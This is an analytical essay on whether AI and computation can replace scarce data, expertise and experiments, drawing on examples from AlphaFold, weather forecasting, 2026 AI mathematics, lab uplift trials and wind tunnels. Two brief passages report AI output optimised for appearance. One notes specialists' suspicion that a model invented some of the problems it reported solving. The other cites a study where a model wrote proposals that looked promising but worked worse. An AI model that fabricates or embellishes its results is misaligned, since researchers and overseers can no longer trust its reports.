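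Llama 3.1 8B, the model that did the rewriting, had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge outside the collection, which makes these figures harder to interpret than those for repetition. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that outside knowledge isn't the whole explanation. Qin and colleagues used a smaller rewriting model and found that paraphrases beat repetition only for small models. They extrapolate that paraphrasing is nearly useless for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

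The prospects are much better where a computer can check what it generates. A model proposes many solutions to a mathematical problem, a proof checker rejects the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. The improved model then solves harder problems, and those solutions become the next round of training data. For computer code, a set of tests can replace the proof checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, started from random geometric figures and used fixed rules of deduction to work out what followed from each one, which produced 100 million training examples without any human proofs. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program had solved 10.

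Data is hardly scarce in these fields any more. The rules of logic or of a game describe their subject completely, so a computer can derive as many true examples as it has time for. But a proof checker can't show how wheat responds to drought. Duraisamy expects AI to take over the tasks where success is clear and easy to verify, and points out that in turbulence research even the goal is unclear.

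Without any check, errors can build up. Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the previous one (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). Rare cases disappeared first, and eventually the output degenerated. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose someone estimates the mean and variance of people's heights from 100 people, draws 100 imaginary people from a bell curve with those values, estimates again from them, and so on. If the variance is calculated as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, it shrinks by 1% a round on average, because a sample's mean lies closer to that sample than the true mean does. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of what it was, and almost none of the imaginary people are very tall or very short.

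The main reply is that researchers can keep the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares replacing the data in each round with adding to it. In a simple regression model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each generation of data replaces the last, but if the data accumulate, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-round value. In 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model trained on a mix of real text and text generated by a model of the same size clearly outperformed the model that generated the text. Collapse is therefore a much smaller danger when researchers add model output to their observations than when they replace the observations with unchecked output. The remaining worry is about records in which people can no longer tell observations from model output.

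### A few measurements and many predictions

Scientists often want a single number from their data, such as the average blood pressure in a city. Suppose a researcher has measured the blood pressure of some residents and has a model that predicts it for every resident from age and medical history. Treating the predictions as measurements would give a precise answer that may well be wrong, because averaging more predictions doesn't remove an error they share.

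*Prediction-powered inference* uses the measured residents to correct the predictions. If Y is the true value and f the prediction, the estimate is

mean of Y among the measured + λ × (mean of f among everyone − mean of f among the measured)

If the people the researcher happened to measure have unusually high predictions, the bracket is negative and lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on the weight λ.

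When predictions are unlimited, the researcher knows the mean of f among everyone exactly, and the only uncertainty left comes from the n measured people. The variance of the estimate is then

[Var(Y) − 2λ·Cov(Y, f) + λ²·Var(f)] / n

which is smallest at λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). Substituting that value gives Var(Y) × (1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between prediction and truth. An ordinary average of m measurements has a variance of Var(Y)/m. The two are equal when m = n/(1 − r²), so unlimited predictions multiply the true sample by 1/(1 − r²).

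The gain is smaller when the number of predictions is limited. The middle column of the table follows from the general formula in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026).

| Correlation r | Sample multiplied by, with 10 predictions per measurement | With unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
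| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 |

Chen and colleagues point out that, for an average, this limit applies to any unbiased method, provided the researcher has first recalibrated the predictions to fit the truth as well as possible. The ceiling is rather low unless the predictions are very good. When their correlation with the truth is about 0.7 or lower, ten predictions per measurement give nearly all the benefit that predictions can provide. Beyond ten, a better model helps far more than extra predictions, but training one usually takes more measurements.

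In one example, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tests whether certain chemical modifications of proteins are more common in regions without a fixed shape. Biologists had used AlphaFold's predictions to identify such regions. Showing the association took 799 measured regions without the predictions and 316 with them, so adding the predictions had the same effect as having about 2.5 times as many measured regions. Treating the predictions as measurements led to a large overestimate of the association.

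Predictions can also make things worse. The researcher has to estimate the weight λ from the same few measurements, which adds some noise of its own. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data the method only pays above a minimum sample size, which depends on the correlation. If the correlation is zero, it always does worse than ignoring the predictions. (The same arithmetic applies to a clinical trial that uses predicted outcomes to reduce the number of control patients.)

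### How many survey respondents a language model is worth

Opinion surveys are an obvious candidate for replacing data with computation, because a language model can answer a questionnaire in seconds, while recruiting people is slow and expensive. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, gave models invented personal profiles and had them answer questions that real people had already answered. They then looked for the largest number of simulated answers that a researcher could treat as if they came from real people and still get margins of error that usually include the true value.

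For 385 questions on American public opinion, GPT-4o, the best of the eight models tested, was worth about 58 people. For 412 mathematics questions from an online school platform, each model was worth about 20 pupils or fewer. Generating more simulated answers doesn't raise these numbers. If a model's average answer is 10 points too high, the average of a million answers will still be about 10 points too high.

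Giving the model more information about each person helps less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged 0.20. By the formula above, even an unlimited supply of such twins would add only about 4% to the effective sample. The twins' average answer, used alone, was about as far from the truth as the average answer of ten people picked at random.

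Combining real answers with simulated ones slightly increases a study's effective sample size. In a study of moral dilemmas described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), 100,000 predicted decisions raised the effective sample from 10,000 human decisions to at most 11,275. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), language models added less than 3% to the effective size of two large American surveys when the aim was to estimate averages. A more conventional predictor, built from past data, added 12% to one of them. This modest gain requires no further interviews and, in a survey of tens of thousands of people, is equivalent to interviewing thousands more.

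GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may predict people better. How much better is unclear, partly because people may answer the same question differently a month later, which limits the correlation any predictor can reach. *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls for research on where that limit lies.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

Before AlphaFold, researchers usually had to measure a protein's shape, either by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein or by imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope. One structure could take an entire PhD. Since 1971, researchers have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which opened with seven structures. Google DeepMind could use about 170,000 to train AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020. The archive's American branch estimates that replacing a structure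 would cost about $100,000 on average, so reproducing the training data would cost about $17 billion.

AlphaFold also uses a much cheaper kind of data. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and biologists can read the sequences of these versions quickly. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one has to fit the other. A few hundred related sequences therefore contain a lot of information about the shape, and the program learned to interpret it from the measured structures. To get more out of those structures, DeepMind also created synthetic data. An early version of the program predicted the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences, and DeepMind trained the final version on a mixture of measured structures and the more confident predictions.

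In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times the number of structures in the training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described this as a billion years of PhD work done in one. Duraisamy guesses that the training data took 100,000 PhD-years to produce, which implies a return of 10,000 to 1. That ratio is very generous, because it counts every prediction as worth the PhD time needed to measure a structure, and nobody would have spent that time on most of those proteins.

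A biologist who needs the approximate shape of an ordinary protein can now look it up in a database instead of waiting months or years. Measuring structures has also become faster. An X-ray pattern lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the shape, and a predicted structure often gives crystallographers a good enough starting point to recover it. They still deposit more than 10,000 measured structures a year. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions directly with X-ray data and found that even some very confident ones were wrong in places. Their title calls the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments without replacing them.

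AlphaFold 2 solved one problem, predicting a protein's static shape from its sequence. How the protein moves, what it does in a living cell and what happens when it fails are separate questions, and no dataset like the Protein Data Bank exists for them. A drug developer who has the shape still has to find a compound that works on the protein and test that compound in people. If determining the structure used to take one year of a twelve-year programme, doing it instantly speeds up the whole programme by a factor of 1.09.

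### Weather records made by physics models

In weather forecasting, the scarce input was a complete record of past weather, which an AI model learns from most easily. Meteorologists have had plenty of measurements for decades, but these come from scattered places and times, with large gaps over the oceans. They used physics models to produce a complete record through a procedure called *reanalysis*.

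A weather centre runs a physics model of the atmosphere forward for several hours from an estimated starting state. It compares the result with all the measurements from those hours, adjusts the starting state until the model fits them as closely as the measurement errors allow, and moves on to the next period. The equations carry information from places with instruments to places without them. A wind measured over Ireland, for example, limits how the air over the Atlantic could have been moving the day before. The European weather centre's reanalysis, ERA5, covers every hour since 1940 on a grid of about 31 kilometres, including stretches of ocean where nobody was taking measurements.

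Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of this record, and it can produce a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute. Duraisamy, citing Karen Willcox, notes that this was possible only because of more than 50 years of work on simulators and on methods for combining them with measurements.

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026), the DeepMind model published in August 2026 makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Forecasters have traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade, so this improvement equals roughly ten years of ordinary progress. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model with the center's official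 forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about equally well.

The reanalysis is least accurate for hurricane strength, because its 31-kilometre grid blurs the narrow ring of violent wind around the eye. To forecast hurricanes, DeepMind therefore added records of nearly 5,000 observed storms. Every new forecast still starts from current measurements, so the AI model does not reduce the need for satellites, balloons and aircraft.

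### What computation cannot supply

The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. All the gains above are consistent with this. A second pass or an ensemble extracts information that the first pass missed. Reanalysis and proof checkers add information from outside the dataset, such as physical laws or rules of logic, and a rewriting model adds some of what it learned from other text. More computing won't produce an answer that the observations don't contain and no known law implies.

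Cell biology is largely in that position. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell", a model on which biologists could run experiments without growing anything. Asimov Press argues that computation alone can't produce one. Nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene inserted into it. Hundreds of the genes in *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, still have no known function. Most measurements are snapshots of one kind of molecule at one moment, so even a very large collection of them may contain little information about how a cell changes over time. Amodei also describes biology's data shortage as one of quality more than quantity, because data rarely isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.

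Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the limit directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all strong hurricanes (categories 3 to 5) from a weather model's training data and then had it forecast some of the strongest. The model consistently underestimated their strength, even though it had learned from decades of other weather. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model forecast strong storms there fairly well, using what it had learned from the other basins.

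## Replacing scarce expertise with AI labour

When existing observations do not contain an answer, a scientist has to choose which new ones to make, and somebody has to make them. Both tasks take expertise, which people acquire in different ways. A crystallographer learns from the literature which proteins other laboratories have failed to crystallise, and AI is a good replacement for this reading. They learn to judge which untried protein is worth a year's work by watching dozens of projects succeed or fail. Researchers call this ability *research taste*, and how well AI can replace it is disputed. They learn to lift a crystal a tenth of a millimetre wide out of its drop without cracking it through years at the bench, and AI is so far a poor replacement for this manual skill.

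### Knowing the literature

Every discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn before it can contribute. Benjamin F. Jones called this the *burden of knowledge* in a 2009 paper. Students can respond by training for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and Jones found signs of both in American patent records. Inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years a decade, they were moving between fields less often, and their teams were growing by 17% a decade. In a 2010 study, Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their breakthroughs about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start.

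The extra years of training may be a smaller loss than the narrowness of each researcher's expertise. Someone who does research from 30 to 65 loses less than 3% of a career with each additional year of study. Narrowness is harder to make up for. If a subject has 100 specialities, there are 4,950 pairs in which an idea from one might solve a problem in the other, and a person who has mastered three specialities knows both sides of only three of those pairs. Teams help, but only after people who need each other's expertise have met.

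A language model has read something from all 100. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that AI therefore removes the burden of knowledge, and gives an example from OpenAI's work on brain disease. Thousands of AI agents each took one gene disruption from an atlas of the mouse brain, analysed how cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's team estimated that people working through the disruptions one at a time would have needed between several months and a year. (The explanations still need experiments to test them.)

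Mathematicians have seen AI apply specialist knowledge to distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite trick, and two papers built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run.

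Some research problems listed as open already have published solutions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős marked 685 of 1,105 as open in October 2025. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" meant roughly that at least one professional had searched the internet for a solution without finding one. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of these problems and notable partial progress on ten more. Such finds save a lot of work, but they also make statistics on what AI can solve harder to interpret. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that screened 700 Erdős conjectures and reported results on 13, and warns that the 13 include both new solutions and existing ones that were only located.

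Training more people is an imperfect alternative, since the most able tend to become researchers first. Ekerdt and Wu, quoted by Noahpinion, estimate that the expansion of American research lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%. Copies of an AI system are all equally able, although they also share the same blind spots.

### Buying skill with repeated attempts

Computing power can also make up for a lack of skill, because a weak solver can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

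1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt (p) | Chance of success in 300 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

A solver with a tenth of the skill, measured by p, needs about ten times as many attempts. The exchange rate between skill and computing power is therefore nearly constant while p is small but positive, which makes this an unusually generous form of substitution. At p = 0 it fails completely. (Tadepalli's model of AI research, in which no number of weak researchers can replace a strong one, is an extreme case of this kind.)

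The average of p, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, doesn't show how many problems the model can't solve at all. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts on a collection of 100 problems succeed. If p is 1% for every problem, 300 attempts at each will solve about 95 of them. But if p is 10% for ten problems and zero for the other 90, the average is still 1%, and 300 attempts at each will solve only those ten.

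Distinguishing a small chance of success per attempt, p, from zero takes many failures. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a simple program that lets a language model keep working on a proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. On one open Erdős problem, number 125, all sixteen attempts failed because the checking software ran out of time. Even if p were 17%, sixteen failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved the same problem with the same language model and a more elaborate search, so p was not zero for every method.

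One long attempt can be a better use of money than several fresh starts. On five other Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues found that one long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, failures included, while groups of three attempts cost $202 to do at least as well. In a long attempt, the AI can learn from its own dead ends. With larger budgets, though, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

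In other kinds of research, an agent may find much the same things every time it runs. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The model compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, so a second trip round the orchard brings in few more. As of March 2026, an agent could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of a professional's labour, but two runs did not give two weeks' worth.

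Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If an expert needs a day to read each of 300 attempts, the laboratory has replaced one expert's skill with 300 days of another expert's work. A quick but unreliable test is not much better. Suppose p is 1% and the test accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. For every 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so five in six of the accepted answers are wrong. To make 99% of them correct, the test could accept only about one wrong answer in 10,000. Few sciences have a test that good. Epoch AI's *open problems* are mathematical questions chosen because they have no published solution, but a program can tell whether a proposed one is right.

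### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has such a test for most of its questions. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step of an argument, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. The main remaining risk is that the statement in Lean differs from the one mathematicians meant, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. One of OpenAI's October papers shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region that nobody had been able to exclude. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the paper is 199 pages long and the statement in Lean is nine lines long.

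OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and the 722 manuscripts report progress on 372 of them, or 9%. By the company's count, they fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". Leech and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results came with machine-checkable proof code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none with such code, over a sign error and corrected fourteen more.

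Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent a total of $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. Even the higher figure would cover only a few weeks of a mathematician's pay. OpenAI has not published the list of failures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the other 3,600 problems need more attempts or a better model.

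In September the same model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that formalising and checking the proof took another 17 hours. On 26 October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with internal Claude models.

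In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

That is a rare direct measurement of a speed-up, for one stated outcome. Thirty-two in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the best earlier year and more than 60 times the average since 1992. Both multiples exceed Duraisamy's ceiling of 10 for pure mathematics. That ceiling may have been too low, but more likely it describes a different outcome, because Duraisamy was estimating the progress of the field, which includes understanding a proof and building on it.

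AI can't keep solving these problems at this rate. Mathematicians accumulated the 100 problems over many decades, and AI has suddenly solved a third of them, leaving fewer than 70. The jump doesn't seem to be explained by AI being good at hunting for counterexamples, where one lucky find settles the question. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, counterexamples settled 21% of the problems.

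Mathematics is unusual because expertise is its only scarce input. Mathematicians need no specimens, instrument time or ethics approval, and checking a proof written in Lean takes only computer time. Proving a theorem takes almost nothing but knowledge, judgement and effort, and language models can supply some of each. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* contrasts mathematics with physics, where several theories may be mathematically sound and only an experiment can decide between them. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, without success.

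A proof can pass a computer check and still answer the wrong question or differ from the written paper. When Moalla and colleagues ran their program on 236 supposedly open problems from a public collection of formal statements, it settled eight. It also "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem since 2003, because the Lean statement left out a hypothesis. Left to Solve, a website that sets volunteers' AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, some of these are correct proofs of wrongly stated questions, and many of the problems concern number sequences in an online encyclopedia. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the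 Lean version solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), but mathematicians who study the paper are not studying the argument the computer checked.

### Skill of hand

Much of what a good experimenter knows never reaches the literature. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. A language model trained on text also starts without this unwritten knowledge.

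The best evidence on whether AI can fill a gap in expertise comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together made up a demanding biology workflow. Half had help from language models and the other half had only the internet. The investigators did not know which participants were in which group.

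Four of the 77 people with AI completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the comparison could have detected little except a very large effect. The results for individual tasks are more informative. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Active Site estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate benefit is therefore likely, but a large benefit or none at all is also possible.

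The results are very different for desk work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices difficult written and computational problems in biology, with up to 13 hours to solve some of them. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Current models therefore seem to replace much of a biologist's knowledge but rather little of their practical laboratory skill.

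Partial skill is less useful in a long procedure than in a short one, because every step has to succeed. If a worker succeeds at each of five steps 60% of the time, the whole procedure works 8% of the time. At 80% a step it works 33% of the time, and at 95% a step it works 77% of the time. A novice can also repeat failed steps, and the formula for repeated attempts applies to lab work as well as to proofs. But each attempt in the lab takes days and uses up material, and the worker may learn only at the end that an early step went wrong.

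Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar are more optimistic in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect that before robots become good and plentiful, AI systems will provide the expertise and direct human workers in physical tasks. People who had lost office jobs to AI could join this workforce. Applied to a laboratory, this would mean that a few months of training could replace years of apprenticeship, with an AI system watching through a camera and explaining each movement.

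The trials don't refute this, because their participants decided for themselves when to ask for help and what to ask, and a novice often doesn't notice what an expert would ask about. In the desk study, language models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, which suggests that the novices sometimes limited the results. An AI system in charge could avoid that problem, and the models of late 2026 are far better than those of mid-2025. But a camera doesn't show how hard someone is pressing, and a worker who has heard the correct instruction may still need a hundred tries to carry it out. AI direction would probably replace supervision and troubleshooting first, and manual skill much later, unless robotic laboratories remove the need for it.

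### The dispute over research taste

Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model, rather than show, that human judgement will remain indispensable at some stages of research for roughly the next ten years. They define judgement as a sense of what matters, practically and morally, which includes forming hunches about causes, drawing analogies and weighing conflicting aims. They expect it to be hardest to replace where data are sparse, but do not rule out that AI will eventually have it. Iyer goes further and calls research taste the main bottleneck on what AI can do for research today, partly because nobody can build a training environment in which an AI system rediscovers the history of technology and is graded on its choices.

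Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Iyer cites, thinks research taste comes from experience of how projects turn out, and that people differ in how much they learn from each one. A human researcher may complete a few dozen projects in a career. The published record contains millions, though it leaves out most of the failures.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn from that record. Given two competing ideas from AI papers, the model had to predict which had performed better in experiments. A model trained on 6,000 such pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On a test in language processing, the system scored 64.4% and 25 experts scored 48.9%, which is about chance. Strong models without the special training also did no better than chance. In neuroscience,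 Luo and colleagues (2024) had models and experts choose between the real summary of a study and a version with an altered result. The models were right 81% of the time and the experts 63%.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that machines can't have taste, and they suggest that people's taste is worse than they think. But in both tests, someone else had already come up with the ideas. Si and colleagues compared ideas from a 2024 language model with ideas from experts in natural language processing. Reviewers who read only the proposals rated the AI ideas as more novel. Then 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Once reviewers had seen the results, their scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The model had learned to write proposals that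 looked promising, which is easier than proposing ideas that work.

Mathematics in 2026 offers evidence for both sides. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said a public OpenAI model had twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. Choosing a promising approach is a large part of taste, and models can now do it for many problems. The evidence that they can choose the problems is weaker, because OpenAI started from a collection of questions, most of which mathematicians had presumably posed. Some specialists suspect that the model invented a few of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did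 not answer a question about this.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant. A sceptical blog post, *Slopocalypse*, argues that solving listed problems was only ever a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI produced solutions on an industrial scale. Defector's article argues that mathematicians used to come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so if machines settle the old ones without that struggle, good questions could become the scarce input. We don't yet know whether AI can pose good questions, and this is hard to test because the value of a conjecture may take decades to become clear. Choosing what to research also depends partly on values. A model can predict which of two diseases a laboratory is more likely to cure, but people have to decide which cure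 they should want more.

How much a shortage of taste slows a field depends on how much time and money it takes to test a bad idea. Suppose one idea in twenty works, and better taste would raise that to one in ten, saving ten failed trials for each success. In mathematics, at $500 a trial, the saving is $5,000, and a developer can pay for the extra attempts instead. In a laboratory where each trial takes six months and trials run one after another, the same improvement saves five years. Fields with slow trials also produce the fewest completed trials from which a person or a model could learn better taste.

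## Replacing experiments and physical access

Good judgement is valuable when trials are slow, but a laboratory can also change the trials. It can simulate an experiment, let an algorithm choose which experiments to run, or have robots do the work, possibly in another city. Simulation has the longest track record, and its best-documented use is in aircraft design.

### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

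Engineers used to choose the shape of a wing by building scale models of many candidates and measuring each one in a wind tunnel. *Computational fluid dynamics* (CFD) calculates the airflow instead. A CFD program divides the air around the aircraft into millions of small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion for all of them.

Garrett (2006), in *Testimony of Michael Garrett*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Boeing had tested 77 wings in wind tunnels to arrive at the final one for the 767 in 1980. Twenty-five years later, he said, it built and tested 11 for the 787, which took fewer people and less time to design. The head of the 787 programme, quoted by Boeing (2003), had put the 767 count at more than 50. A slide from Boeing (2008) shows the fall in wings tested alongside a 60-fold rise in the number of simulations.

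Yet Boeing (2004) expected to spend more than 15,000 hours in wind tunnels on the 787, which is over 20 months of testing day and night. Simulation can eliminate most of the candidate wing shapes, but once engineers have settled on one, they still have to find out how the aircraft behaves in every condition it might meet, such as with its flaps down or an engine out. Malik and Bushnell (2012) put the number of tunnel measurements for a typical aircraft at between 500,000 and a million in their NASA study, *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D*.

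For cruising flight, designers by then used tunnels only to check the final shape. But cruise makes up less than 20% of the aerodynamic work on a large airliner. By Amdahl's law, doing that part instantly would make the aerodynamic work at most 1.25 times as fast.

It isn't clear whether wind tunnel testing has fallen. In *After 40 Years Why Hasn’t the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?*, Kraft wrote in 2010 that developing an aircraft took as many tunnel hours as it had 20 years earlier, although the tunnels had become at least four times as efficient. Malik and Bushnell report that the Boeing 777 and 787 needed significantly less testing than earlier designs. They also cite a RAND Corporation survey of industry, which credits computational fluid dynamics (CFD) with cutting test hours by about half for some work, mainly at cruise. The accounts probably differ partly because they consider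 different aircraft. Kraft worked at a US Air Force test centre, and modern military aircraft have computerised controls that need more tunnel data per design than older ones did. Engineers seem to have used some of the tunnel time they saved to develop more demanding aircraft.

CFD is most accurate when the air follows the surface smoothly. At steep angles or with the flaps out, the air breaks away into eddies of many sizes, and the program can only calculate those larger than its cells. Halving the width of the cells makes eight times as many and requires time steps half as long, so the calculation takes 16 times as much computing. Malik and Bushnell estimate that computers have become about ten million times faster since the early 1960s. By this rule, using all of that extra speed to shrink the cells would make them only about 56 times narrower.

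Boeing engineers once simulated a test wing set up for high lift and found three different solutions for the same flight condition, according to OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An engineer can't determine which of the three a real wing would follow by doing more computing of the same kind. Malik and Bushnell estimated that it would take more than 20 years of ordinary progress in computers before such turbulence could be calculated from first principles. Until then, engineers would need more wind-tunnel tests to develop better approximations, so computing and wind-tunnel tests are complements for this part of the work.

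According to an Embry-Riddle textbook, some critics in the 1980s expected CFD to close the wind tunnels. NASA's Langley centre did close 22 between 1980 and 2012, but partly because industry was designing fewer new aircraft and NASA had started charging for tunnel time. DNW's *Why aerospace still needs wind tunnels* (2026) reports that its large Dutch tunnel, built to last 20 years, is running close to full capacity after 50. Replacing some certification tests with analysis was still a "long-pursued idea" in June 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026).

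Kraft argues that eliminating wind tunnels would save only a fraction of one per cent of a programme's cost, while shortening development by months or years would save billions. Much of the delay comes from problems that neither tunnels nor simulations reveal. Flight tests of a military aircraft uncover an average of ten structural flaws, and fixing a serious one can cost up to $1 billion and take more than a year.

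### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

American weapons laboratories had to stop nuclear testing before they had a substitute for it. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests when it stopped in 1992, and it has not resumed. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the programme that replaced testing, which Reis helped to design as a senior official at the Department of Energy. The programme combines computer models, laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the records of past tests.

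The planners expected it to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as testing had cost. They wanted computers 10,000 times as fast within a decade. The usual doubling every 18 months would have made them only about 100 times as fast, so the laboratories had to help the computer industry develop a new kind of machine. They met the target. Each of the three laboratories also got a major new experimental facility.

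In 1999, seven years after the country's last nuclear test, the US Senate rejected a treaty banning such tests. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch had warned senators that it was too early to judge whether the programme could replace testing. In 2014 a congressional panel concluded that the programme had sustained confidence in the weapons. The switch therefore took between seven and 22 years, with ample money and strong political backing.

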